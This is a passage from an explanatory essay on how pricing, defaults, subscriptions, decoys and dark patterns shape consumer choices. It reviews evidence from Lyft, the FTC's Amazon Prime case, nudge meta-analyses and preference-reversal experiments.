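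They then ran an experiment with 21 million riders over about two months. In the most profitable version, Lyft lowered ordinary fares that were up to nine cents above a whole dollar, so that $14.05 became $13.99. It also raised shared-ride fares that were just below a whole dollar, which nudged some riders towards ordinary rides, which had higher margins. Profit per rider rose by 0.39%, although the cut in ordinary fares affected only about 7% of sessions. Riders who got these lower fares also opened the app slightly more often, so they evidently didn't resent the endings.

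A bolder policy would end every fare in 99 cents. Fares of $14.10, $14.40, $14.60 and $14.90 average $14.50, but with θ at 0.5, riders perceive the average as $14.25. If Lyft lowered the first fare to $13.99 and raised the other three to $14.99, the average would rise to $14.74, but riders would still perceive it as about $14.25. Lyft would sell about as many rides and earn roughly 25 cents more on each, or around $160 million a year. This projection assumes that riders wouldn't catch on once every fare ended in 99.

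The same bias affects how buyers read other numbers, such as a car's mileage. List and colleagues cite a study by Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor of millions of used-car auctions, in which cars with mileage just under a multiple of 10,000, such as 69,800, sold for $150 to $200 more than cars just over it, such as 70,100. In *More than a Penny's Worth*, Strulov-Shlain used sales of 3,500 products at 25 American supermarket chains and found that customers responded to a one-cent rise from a price ending in 99 as if it were more than 20 cents.

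| What buyers partly overlook | Share ignored (θ) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on toiletries | About 0.65 | Shelf-tag experiment in one shop |
| Cents in a Lyft fare | About 0.5 | Over 600 million sessions, then an experiment with 21 million riders |
| Miles past the last 10,000 on a used car | 0.30 | Millions of auctions |
| Cents in a supermarket price | About 0.2 | Sales records for 3,500 products |

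The Lyft estimate is the most reliable, because shops and car sellers often aim for numbers just under a round one. A car sold at 69,800 miles may differ in other ways from one sold at 70,100. But the estimates could also differ because people pay more attention to the cents on a carton of milk than on a ride home.

### Sellers misjudge the bias too

If going one cent above a 99 ending can lose a shop as many sales as a 20-cent rise, far more prices should end in 99 than do. Chicago Booth Review's *Retailers Underestimate the Power of a Penny in Pricing* reports that only a quarter to a third of prices ended that way in data that include 1,710 popular products at one American retailer. Strulov-Shlain inferred from the prices how strong retailers seemed to think the bias was. In an early version of the study, according to the same article, customers acted as if the last cent were worth 15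 to 25 cents, while retailers priced as if customers saw it as 1.5 to 3 cents. The later abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why do so many prices end with 99 cents?* (2023), estimates that this error costs retailers 1 to 4% of potential gross profits.

Lyft missed the effect despite having more data than any supermarket. It had tried fares ending in 99 cents in a handful of cities and found no benefit, but the test was too small to detect one. Its pricing software couldn't detect the effect either, because engineers had built it on the assumption that demand falls smoothly as prices rise. That assumption was a sensible way to keep fares stable, but it ruled out a sudden drop in demand at each whole dollar.

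Sellers can also overlook fees that their rivals charge. In *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, Tran, Madio and colleagues studied how prices changed when Airbnb began to include cleaning fees in the prices it showed to European users. Cleaning fees fell by 2 to 4%, but hosts who had never charged a cleaning fee raised their nightly price by 5 to 6%. Some of these hosts had apparently been comparing their price with their rivals' prices excluding fees, and so had been charging less than they needed to.

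### Why this evidence is stronger than the evidence on arbitrary anchors

An arbitrary anchor should not sway people who know what something is worth to them, but they can still overpay if they overlook a fee. A woman who values a concert ticket at $95 loses $5 if she buys it without noticing a fee that brings the total to $100. She is mistaken about the price rather than the ticket's value to her, so knowing the band well wouldn't help.

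This also makes it easier to tell whether a choice was bad. We can work out a ticket's full price by adding the fee, but we have no such way to work out what a student should bid for a keyboard. Chetty and colleagues assume that people's purchases when they see the full price show what they really want. On that assumption, the choices of StubHub visitors who saw upfront prices show what the others would have done if they had seen the total from the start.

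The studies are also far larger, and the customers were spending their own money on things they had set out to buy. The Amsterdam dice experiment, with 316 students, was too small to detect a change like Lyft's 0.39%. Their quality varies, though, and the studies of shelf tags and eBay auctions would not be convincing on their own.

Even a well-documented effect may cost each buyer little. A shopper who forgets the tax on a $5 deodorant pays 37 cents more than she expected, and she may reasonably prefer that to doing sums in the aisle. Price endings may even help some shoppers. A supermarket that lowers a price from $5.15 to $4.99 to sell more also saves its customers 16 cents, which is why Chicago Booth Review describes the overall effect of retailers' errors on shoppers as ambiguous. List and colleagues also mention the economist Kaushik Basu's argument that if every price ended in 99,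 shoppers could safely ignore the cents because they would already know them. Lyft's riders couldn't safely do this, since their fares could end in anything from 00 to 99.

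## Defaults, decoys and obstacles to leaving

A *default* is the option a person gets by doing nothing, so it can cost her money without any decision on her part. Suppose one travel website adds $12 of insurance to every ticket unless the customer unticks a box, and another adds it only if she ticks the box. The first site will probably sell far more insurance, even though the policy and price are the same and changing the selection takes one click on either site.

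Organ donation is the best-known example. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that countries that signed up everyone who didn't object typically had more than 90% of people on the donor list, while countries that asked people to sign up had far fewer. The two groups of countries also differ in other ways, so experiments are a better way to measure the effect of the default itself.

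### Why people keep the default

People keep default insurance partly because doing so takes no effort. A single click is hardly an obstacle, but whoever sets the default can make switching harder. People in Chile could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but the government later required a notarised statement.

People may also take the default as advice. A ticked box suggests that the company thinks most travellers should have insurance. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

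The default can also become the reference point. Suppose the $12 insurance is worth $8 to the traveller. She won't buy it if the box is empty, but if the box is already ticked, she may feel that unticking it means losing $8 of cover to gain $12. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the lost cover feels like $18, so she keeps the insurance and overpays by $4. At that ratio, she would keep any $12 cover worth more than $5.33 to her.

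Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared people who had to opt in with people who had to opt out. The average effect size was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), compared with 0.23 in a similar analysis of healthy-eating nudges, such as smaller plates. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. At that average, if 30% of travellers would tick an insurance box themselves, about 57% would keep the insurance if the box were already ticked.

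Publication bias doesn't seem to explain the result. One check even suggested that some large effects were missing and put the average at 0.80, although such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. The default clearly worked in 46 of the 58 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two. Defaults had stronger effects on purchases than on other decisions, and probably weaker ones on environmental choices.

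To compare the three explanations, two coders judged how far each experiment involved effort, implied advice or a sense of already having the option. Defaults had stronger effects where implied advice or a sense of already having the option seemed to play a part, but effort made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against effort as an explanation, because few of the experiments made switching difficult. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) varied effort directly, using a browser extension that changed the cookie notices people saw. In their preliminary results, hiding the other options behind an extra click increased cookie acceptance the most, and purely visual changes had a smaller effect.

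The effect of a default may also depend on how much time people have. *The Limits of Defaults* describes four experiments in which defaults helped most when people had little time to decide, and had little or no effect when people had more time. A shopper hurrying through a checkout page is probably closer to the first case.

### Why automatic saving adds less than early studies implied

Many American employers enrol new staff in a retirement savings plan unless they opt out, and some also raise each person's contribution every year by default. Early studies found that far more employees joined when enrolment was automatic. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) asked how much extra money stayed in the accounts. They compared 62,430 employees whom nine firms hired in the year after introducing such policies with 55,937 hired in the year before.

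A calculation based on the early studies' methods gives an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income. Choi and colleagues followed employees for longer, subtracted their withdrawals, and found an increase of 0.6%. On a salary of $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300. Automatic enrolment on its own added 0.6% of income, and automatic yearly increases added 0.2%.

Employees' later choices offset much of the default's effect. Those who had to sign up often did so later, which narrowed the gap with those enrolled automatically. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, though earlier research had suggested that about 85% would. Many also changed jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and people who left a job cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance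 rates are higher in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. But even at Vanguard's rates, automatic enrolment and yearly increases together would raise saving by only 1.1% of income.

The default had a large effect on the first decision, but changing jobs gave employees a reason to look at the money again. A seller can therefore gain more from a default when nothing prompts the customer to reconsider, as with a subscription that renews automatically.

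### Subscriptions that renew themselves

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At two of the clubs, people could buy ten visits for $100 or pay a monthly fee until they cancelled. Members who paid the full monthly fee, which was over $70, went about 4.3 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them about $17. Over their whole membership, they paid about $1,400 on average and could have saved $600 by paying per visit.

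People who joined seem to have overestimated how often they would go. In a small survey, 48 people expected to make 9.5 visits a month, while the clubs' members made about 4.2. The survey took place in California and involved different people, so the comparison is rough. Firmer evidence comes from the clubs' records, which show that an average of 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187, although a short letter was enough to cancel. Members on the monthly contract were also 17% more likely to be enrolled after 14 months than those who had paid for a year. They had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, but their contract, unlike the annual one, did not end by itself.

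Some gym members may have kept paying because they hoped to start going again. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to study what happens when subscriptions stop renewing automatically. After a bank replaces an expired or stolen card, customers usually have to enter the new card details for each service they want to keep. For ten large American subscription services, the share of original subscribers still paying usually fell by about 2 percentage points a month, but around a card replacement it fell by about 8 points a month.

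Einav and colleagues used these drops to estimate the chance that a subscriber thinks about whether to cancel in a given month, which averaged 18% across the ten services. A customer who no longer wants a service and has an 18% chance of cancelling before each bill will pay an average of 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.6, unwanted bills. At $15 a month, that is $68.

This inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87% over what they would earn if everyone reconsidered every month. The increase ranged from 14% for one service to 230% for another, where attentive subscribers would have left after about 4 months instead of 14. When Einav and colleagues instead modelled people as noticing the charge but putting off the trouble of cancelling, the average increase was 120%. The data aren't enough to tell which model is right. Both models also take the original subscribers as given, though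 customers who know that they tend to forget may never sign up.

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, tested for this in an experiment with 1.39 million readers of a European newspaper's website. Readers who reached the paywall were offered a trial subscription that was free or cost €0.99. For some, the trial turned into a paid subscription, with a price that rose to €34.99 a month, unless they cancelled, while for others it ended unless they renewed.

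In a study of a newspaper's trial subscriptions, automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took out any subscription during the trial period by 35%. But it also kept people paying, so for several months after the trial, readers shown the automatically renewing offer spent more days subscribed overall. More than half of those who stayed on after such a trial didn't visit the site in the following two weeks. The difference in days subscribed disappeared after about a year, and readers shown the automatically renewing offer were 23% less likely to subscribe at any point in the study. The newspaper earned about 2.5 cents more per reader from automatic renewal, but by the sixteenth month that gain was no longer statistically significant.

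Miller and colleagues estimate that nearly half of potential subscribers were prone to leave an unwanted subscription running, with only a 15% chance of cancelling in any month. That is close to the 18% from the card data. They also estimate that about nine in ten of these people knew they were prone to this. The exact shares depend on their model, unlike the 35% drop in sign-ups.

The gym records may make the problem look worse because they leave out everyone who foresaw it and never joined. A newspaper that looked only at people who took a trial would have been misled in a similar way. In that group, people with automatic renewal were about 13 times as likely to become paying subscribers for at least a month. So the near-doubling of revenue in the card data may be a fair estimate of how much more existing subscribers pay because of inertia, but it overstates what a seller gains by choosing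 automatic renewal.

### Options that nobody is meant to choose

A default works because people leave it alone. A *decoy* can work even if nobody chooses it, because the seller adds it only to make another option look better. Suppose a shop sells two pairs of headphones and then adds a third:

| Headphones | Price | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $60 | 20 hours |
| Premium | $100 | 40 hours |
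| Decoy | $110 | 35 hours |

With only the first two pairs on the shelf, a buyer has to decide whether 20 more hours of battery life are worth $40. The third pair doesn't help her decide that, but it is clearly worse than the premium pair, which costs less and lasts longer, and not clearly worse than the basic pair, which has a shorter battery life. This comparison leads some buyers to switch to the premium pair. A decoy with a price of $70 and a 15-hour battery would favour the basic pair instead. Either way, buyers who switch break the rule about irrelevant alternatives, which most people endorse when researchers ask them.

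Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first described the decoy effect in 1982, and laboratory experiments have since found it for dozens of kinds of products. In an example from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), 21% of 95 people chose the more expensive and more efficient of two paper shredders. The share rose markedly when the options included a third shredder that was worse than the expensive one in every respect.

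These experiments usually describe products in numbers, as the table does. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect typically vanished when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a quality score. Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher at Stanford, argues in Wiglaf Journal's *Stanford Marketing Researcher Explores the “Decoy Effect”* that this happens because a decoy works only if people see that one option is clearly better than another, whereas someone looking at two television screens judges each picture on its own. His explanation defends the theory, but it also implies that decoys should have little effect on choices among the many products that people judge by eye or taste.

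Online buyers compare diamonds largely by price, weight and grade. In *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (2020), Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner used sales at a leading online jeweller for what they describe as the first test of the decoy effect in a real market. Prices there changed constantly, and better stones sometimes sold for less than worse ones. In an example from UBC Sauder, Wu's business school, a one-carat diamond acts as a decoy for a 1.05-carat one. Such decoys can arise unplanned whenever sellers price their stones separately.

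Wu and Cosguner estimate that when one diamond beat another on every count, shoppers noticed only 11 to 25% of the time, but that the better diamond sold faster when they did. If one shopper in five noticed, and noticing doubled the chance of a purchase, sales of that diamond would rise by 20%. However, such a diamond is often just cheap for its quality, which is a good reason to buy it. The estimate therefore depends on how well a statistical model separates good value from the effect of the decoy, so the evidence that decoys work in real shops is much weaker than the evidence that defaults do.

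### Making it hard to say no

A *dark pattern* is an interface design that gets users to do things they would not otherwise choose. Many dark patterns combine a default with obstacles to changing it. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested several in two large experiments on samples matched to the American online population. Strahilevitz (2022) summarised the results for California's privacy regulator in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*.

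In the first experiment in the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, people answered questions about privacy and were then told that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, which would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. The researchers never took any payment, but the paper reports that participants believed their money was at stake.

The control group could accept or decline. The mild version let people choose between accepting, which the screen recommended, and "Other options". Anyone who picked "Other options" then had to select a statement that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version began the same way but added up to three screens of text with a ten-second countdown. A final prompt asked people to confirm their refusal, and choosing "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

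| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive version worsened the mood of people who declined, and 11% of those who saw it quit the survey. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without detectable backlash. A company that cares about its reputation may therefore prefer mild dark patterns, which is why Strahilevitz considers them the most insidious.

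In the second experiment, 3,777 people each saw between zero and three dark patterns, in different combinations and with different prices for the plan. At $8.99 a month, 19.8% accepted the plan, compared with 17.3% at $38.99, a difference that chance could explain. The price may have mattered little because the first month was free and 74% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. The gym and subscription data suggest that many of them would have kept paying for a while.

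Some people accepted the plan without knowing it. Half of the participants saw a further question asking whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them answered yes, which meant accepting it, but only half of those people said afterwards that they had signed up.

Dark patterns had the largest effect on people with the least education. Among participants with no more than a high school diploma, acceptance rose from 7.2% with a plain choice to 17.8% with a dark pattern. Among those with a degree, it rose from 17.8% to 22%. Less educated participants were much more likely to turn the plan down when the choice was plain, and dark patterns removed most of that difference. In the first experiment, after the researchers accounted for income and other characteristics, education still predicted who accepted the plan under mild dark patterns, but not under aggressive ones.

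### The Amazon Prime case

Prime is Amazon's membership programme, which costs $14.99 a month and includes free delivery. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon, alleging that confusing screens had led customers to enrol in Prime without knowing it and that Amazon had deliberately made cancelling difficult.

Fortune (2025) reported that a button for refusing Prime read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". This wording presents refusal as giving something up, much like the statement about not protecting one's data in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. To cancel, customers had to click through five pages on a computer or six on a phone, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement with FTC over ‘deceptive’ Prime program*. The FTC alleged that Amazon itself called this process "Iliad", after Homer's very long poem,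 according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

The FTC also argued that Amazon acted knowingly. In internal documents, employees described "subscription driving" as "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* reports an allegation that executives rejected clearer designs between 2017 and 2022. Amazon changed the process in 2022, while the FTC was investigating.

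Amazon and the FTC settled in September 2025, soon after the trial in Seattle began. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), it also agreed to offer a clear button for declining Prime, make cancelling similar to signing up, and pay for an independent monitor. Amazon said it had already made these changes and had always followed the law. The settlement ended the trial without a verdict on how many people the design had misled.

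TheWrap's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations* reports the FTC's own estimate that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million customers. These are different problems. A customer who knows that a trial will renew can turn it down, as many of the newspaper's readers did, but someone who doesn't know she has joined has no reason to think about cancelling. Split equally among 35 million people, the refunds would come to about $43 each, slightly less than the price of three months of Prime.

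## How large the average effect is after correcting for unpublished results

In published experiments, making an option the default raised its take-up by an average of 27 percentage points. Most techniques have smaller effects than defaults, and publication bias can exaggerate the effect of a typical one. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how large this exaggeration is, mostly using evidence on nudges.

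*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of more than 200 papers with about two million participants. The nudges included defaults, reminders and information, such as letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours'. After the researchers corrected some errors in the data, the average effect size across 447 results was 0.43. If behaviour follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of nudged people would do more of the desired thing than the average person in the control group.

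Mertens and her colleagues saw signs of publication bias because small studies reported larger effects. The average fell to 0.31 when they assumed moderate bias and to 0.08 when they assumed severe bias. They thought the evidence for severe bias was incomplete and kept 0.43 as their main result. In July 2022, the same journal published replies that put the average close to zero.

### How a selection model corrects the average

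A *selection model* estimates how many results are missing and what the average effect would be if they were included. Researchers using one assume that the true effects of the nudges follow a bell curve and that some kinds of result are less likely to be published than others. They also allow for chance errors in the results, which tend to be larger in small studies. A computer tries many values for the average effect, the spread of effects and the publication rates, and keeps the combination that best fits the published results.

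Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, estimate that negative or insignificant results on nudges reached print at only 8.3% of the rate of positive, significant ones. So each one in print stands for about twelve that researchers obtained. Suppose journals contain 60 significant results that average 0.5 and ten other results that average zero. The published average is 0.43. But if those ten stand for 120, the true average is

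(60 × 0.5 + 120 × 0) ÷ 180 ≈ 0.17

If the ten results averaged −0.2 instead, the same calculation would give 0.03. The corrected figure therefore depends heavily on a few unimpressive results that happened to be published.

*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a selection model and two simpler corrections. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined selection models with models based on study size, giving the most weight to those that best predicted the data. Publication bias inflates the results of small studies most, so models based on study size fit a line through the published effects to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find.

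| Method | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| No correction (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 |
| Selection model (Szaszi and colleagues) | −0.01 |
| Only studies with adequate samples (Szaszi and colleagues) | 0.07 |
| Filling in results that seem to be missing (Szaszi and colleagues) | 0.08 |
| Combined models (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 |
| Combined models, using only each study's most precise result (Maier and colleagues) | 0.11 |
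| Selection model that allows for p-hacking (Cai and colleagues) | 0.17 |

(*P-hacking* means adjusting an analysis until the result is significant.)

All the corrections put the average far below 0.43, but they don't show that it is zero. In Maier's main analysis, the data fitted an average of zero about as well as any other average. The evidence against an effect was strong for information nudges but inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults. The estimate from Cai and colleagues has a standard error of 0.13, so it is compatible with an average anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.43.

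The selection model's estimate of −0.01 has a standard error of 0.02, which is probably too small. Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, tested such models on simulated data with a known amount of bias. The models' 95% confidence intervals for the amount of bias contained the true value only about half the time.

### Whether an average of unlike nudges means anything

In their 2022 Data Colada blog post *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the largest and smallest effects on food choices in Mertens's data. The largest, 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served 50% more pasta on some days and customers ate more of it. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online study in which people imagined ordering from a menu with a separate vegetarian section. The average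 of the two is 1.42, which a restaurant could not use to predict the effect of changing either its portions or its menu. Barbara Rolls, the pasta researcher, told Simmons and his colleagues that her study had not involved a nudge.

Simmons and his colleagues also found it implausible that the true average was zero. Defaults clearly change behaviour, so the average could be zero only if other nudges backfired badly enough to cancel out the effect of defaults.

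Maier's team answered in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that an average helps people judge individual results. Most diners would trust a restaurant with 4.7 stars from 200 reviews over one with five stars from two reviews, because two good reviews could easily be luck. In one study in Mertens's data, researchers texted teenagers reminders to go to bed. The study found no overall effect on sleep, but the meta-analysis included only its result for 20 white students, an effect size of 1.18. Given how little other reminders achieve, Maier's team would lower that estimate to 0.07. They conceded that their title should have said "no overall evidence", since some nudges may well work. They estimated that about a fifth have an effect above 0.3.

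In reply, Simmons and his colleagues imagined a street with three structures that were two storeys, two metres and two Taylor Swifts high. Their average height is "two", with no variation, but the number is meaningless because the units differ. This is a fair criticism of averaging studies of pasta with studies of menus, but it is less convincing for reminders, where the results of similar studies are a good reason to doubt a striking result from 20 teenagers.

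### The bell curve behind the near-zero average

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a reanalysis from September 2026, questions the models' assumption that effects follow a bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. If the curve is centred near zero, almost as many nudges backfire as work, so researchers must have left most of the failures unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most had effects just above zero and a few had large ones. The data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

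The reanalysis therefore averages only the nudges that work in the intended direction, which gives 0.26 with Maier's method and 0.44 with a selection model. These figures show that a near-zero average is compatible with many real effects, but they aren't estimates of what a typical nudge achieves. If effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would still average 0.40, and a persuader can't know in advance that a nudge will fall in that half.

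Replication Index also explains the very large pasta effect. Everyone who finished the dish got the same score, and this lack of variation between customers inflated the effect size. The effect was about 0.80 when measured by calories in the whole meal.

### Complete records from government trials

These corrections have to infer what the missing results were. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this by obtaining every trial from two American *nudge units*, teams that apply behavioural science to government services. In a typical trial, a city sent postcards urging people to repair their homes, or an agency simplified an email about a savings plan. DellaVigna and Linos compared these trials with nudges in academic papers, leaving out defaults in both groups:

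| | Academic papers | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nudges | 74 | 243 |
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share of people who acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

At the nudge units' starting rate, an increase of 1.4 percentage points is an effect size of about 0.04. That happens to match the main estimate from Maier's team, although the two sets of nudges differ.

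Some of the academic average came from weak studies. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) traced the three largest effects to one experiment in a Swedish supermarket. A researcher dressed as an employee told shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than the others, and the organic share of sales apparently rose from 25% to 76%. But the experiment compared these sales with the previous week's, not with purchases by a randomly chosen group of shoppers. DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked half of the academic results and lowered the average to 6.4 points, still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

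DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the original gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. The strongest result was just above the threshold for significance in nine of the 26 academic papers and just below it in only two. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, whereas the nudge units relied on letters and emails.

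A persuader with more freedom might do better than 1.4 points, because government constraints largely ruled out changes to defaults. The average also includes every version tested in each trial, though an agency could then use only the best one.

### Environmental behaviour and a test of 22 messages

The estimated average effect on environmental behaviour is similarly low, but it depends heavily on the correction method. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from field studies that encouraged people, without paying them, to save energy, recycle or drive less. The average improvement was 0.09 before correction and zero afterwards. The data fitted an average of zero about 64 times better than a non-zero one, but that result came almost entirely from a model based on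 study size. With selection models alone, the average was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive.

Models based on study size can remove real effects if the small studies used stronger methods, such as talking to people in person. Small studies can also exaggerate effects for reasons other than publication bias. Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019), who collected the data for *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action on climate change*, warn that studies asking people to commit to a goal include only those who agree to commit. The most stable results came from the largest trials, which mostly gave people information or compared them with their neighbours and found effects below 0.1.

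A *megastudy* makes interventions easier to compare by testing many of them on the same population at the same time. Katherine Milkman and colleagues published one in 2022 in which almost 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers received either one of 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination or no message. The messages raised the vaccination rate by an average of 2.0 percentage points over three months. The most successful version told people twice that a flu shot was "waiting for you". Since the control group received no messages, much of the average increase may come from the reminder itself rather than its wording.

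### What to expect from one attempt

Suppose a charity emails 10,000 people, of whom 1,720 would normally give. If a standard change to the email worked as well as the average government nudge, it would bring in about 140 more donors. That would be worthwhile because rewriting an email costs almost nothing. But most of the nudges in the government trials changed behaviour by between −2 and +8 percentage points, so the charity could also lose 200 donors or gain 800.

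These averages are less informative about sellers who want customers to overpay, because most of the trials tested ways to encourage people to do things that were good for them or for others, such as getting vaccinated. Sellers can also use hidden fees and pre-ticked boxes, which the trials of letters and emails did not cover.

It is also unclear how well the best nudges work. Szaszi's team calculated that if publication bias is severe, the average effect is 0.08 and 95% of effects lie between −0.92 and 1.08. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes a night on average but could add 108 minutes or take away 92. Maier's team found a much smaller spread, with a standard deviation of 0.32 after correction. Even so, if effects follow a bell curve, about one nudge in twenty would have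 an effect above 0.57.

Some of this variation may not be real, because publication bias and odd measurements like the one in the pasta study can create apparent differences between nudges. But the same technique seems to work better in some places than in others. Szaszi and colleagues cite an experiment with defaults in 11 groups, in which the effect size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. In another study, fewer people attended a colonoscopy when they received a prearranged appointment than when they had to book their own.

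Experts have trouble predicting which nudges will do well. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the nudge units' average effect, the median answer was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. Professional nudge designers came closer, with a median of 1.95. In the vaccination megastudy, neither experts nor members of the public predicted which message would work best. A persuader with only one attempt should therefore expect a roughly average effect, even if much better messages exist.

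## How biased choices turn into profit, and why competition may not stop it

A seller profits from influencing people's choices only when they accept a trade they would otherwise have refused or made on better terms. A money pump is the purest case, because the victim ends up with exactly what she had before, minus some money. It works on people with cyclical preferences. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, defines these as strictly preferring each item in a sequence to the one before it, but preferring the first item to the last.

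### How the pump works

Suppose a woman can play one of two bets. The safe bet almost always wins $4. The long shot wins $16, but less than a third of the time. Given the choice, she would rather play the safe bet. When she prices the bets separately, however, she says the long shot is worth $6 to her and the safe bet $4. A trader who owns both bets can now make three trades with her:

1. He sells her the long shot for $6.
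2. He swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers.
3. He buys the safe bet back for $4.

She is $2 poorer and has no bet, while the trader has both bets again and can start over. The trader takes no risk, because nobody plays either bet. Her preferences form a circle, since she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet.

A *preference reversal* occurs when someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), based on their earlier finding that people choose between bets mainly by the odds but price them mainly by the prize. They explain it as a kind of anchoring. Someone pricing the long shot starts from the $16 prize and doesn't come down far enough, whereas the safe bet's $4 prize needs hardly any adjustment.

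In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, which used no real money, 173 students chose one bet from each of 12 pairs and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the six pairs reported in detail, 127 students put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely did the opposite, choosing the long shot but putting the higher price on the safe bet, and 83% never did, so carelessness can't explain the pattern. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money after long instructions and practice, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. Six still put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

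These results don't quite show that a trader could have pumped the students. The students had named selling prices, but in the first step of the pump they would have to buy at those prices, and people usually ask more for a thing than they would pay for it. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked another group, with different bets, for the most they would pay, the predicted reversal appeared in 27% of decisions, compared with 43% for selling prices. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while buying prices were slightly below it.

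### From a Las Vegas casino to economists' laboratories

Students playing for little or nothing may not try very hard, so Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran a game at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players who bet their own money. A complete game took one to four hours, and 44 people finished at least one. Their results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75. When the bets were favourable on average, players who had chosen the safe bet later priced the long shot higher 81% of the time, while players who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 10% of the time.

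The casino game also included bets that lost money on average, which players could pay to avoid. These bets helped rule out the possibility that enjoyment of gambling explained the preference reversals. Someone who enjoys gambling might ask a high price for a good long shot just to avoid having to sell it, which would look like a preference reversal. She would also offer less to get out of a bad long shot. But players who had chosen the bad long shot over the bad safe bet later offered more to avoid the long shot than to avoid the safe bet in 76% of cases. This figure is less secure than the one for good bets because it excludes about a third of the pairs, mostly ones in which players were willing to pay to avoid the safe bet but wanted money to give up the long shot.

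Economists doubted the results. According to *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments in 1979 "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They paid some participants a flat $7 and had others play for real stakes. When people chose the safe bet, their choice conflicted with their prices 56% of the time with flat pay and 70% with real stakes. Grether and Plott also suspected that the word "sell" made people haggle out of habit, so they instead asked some participants for the amount that would leave them indifferent, which made little difference. A later Swiss team raised the stakes and found fewer reversals, but 45% of safe-bet choices still conflicted with the prices.

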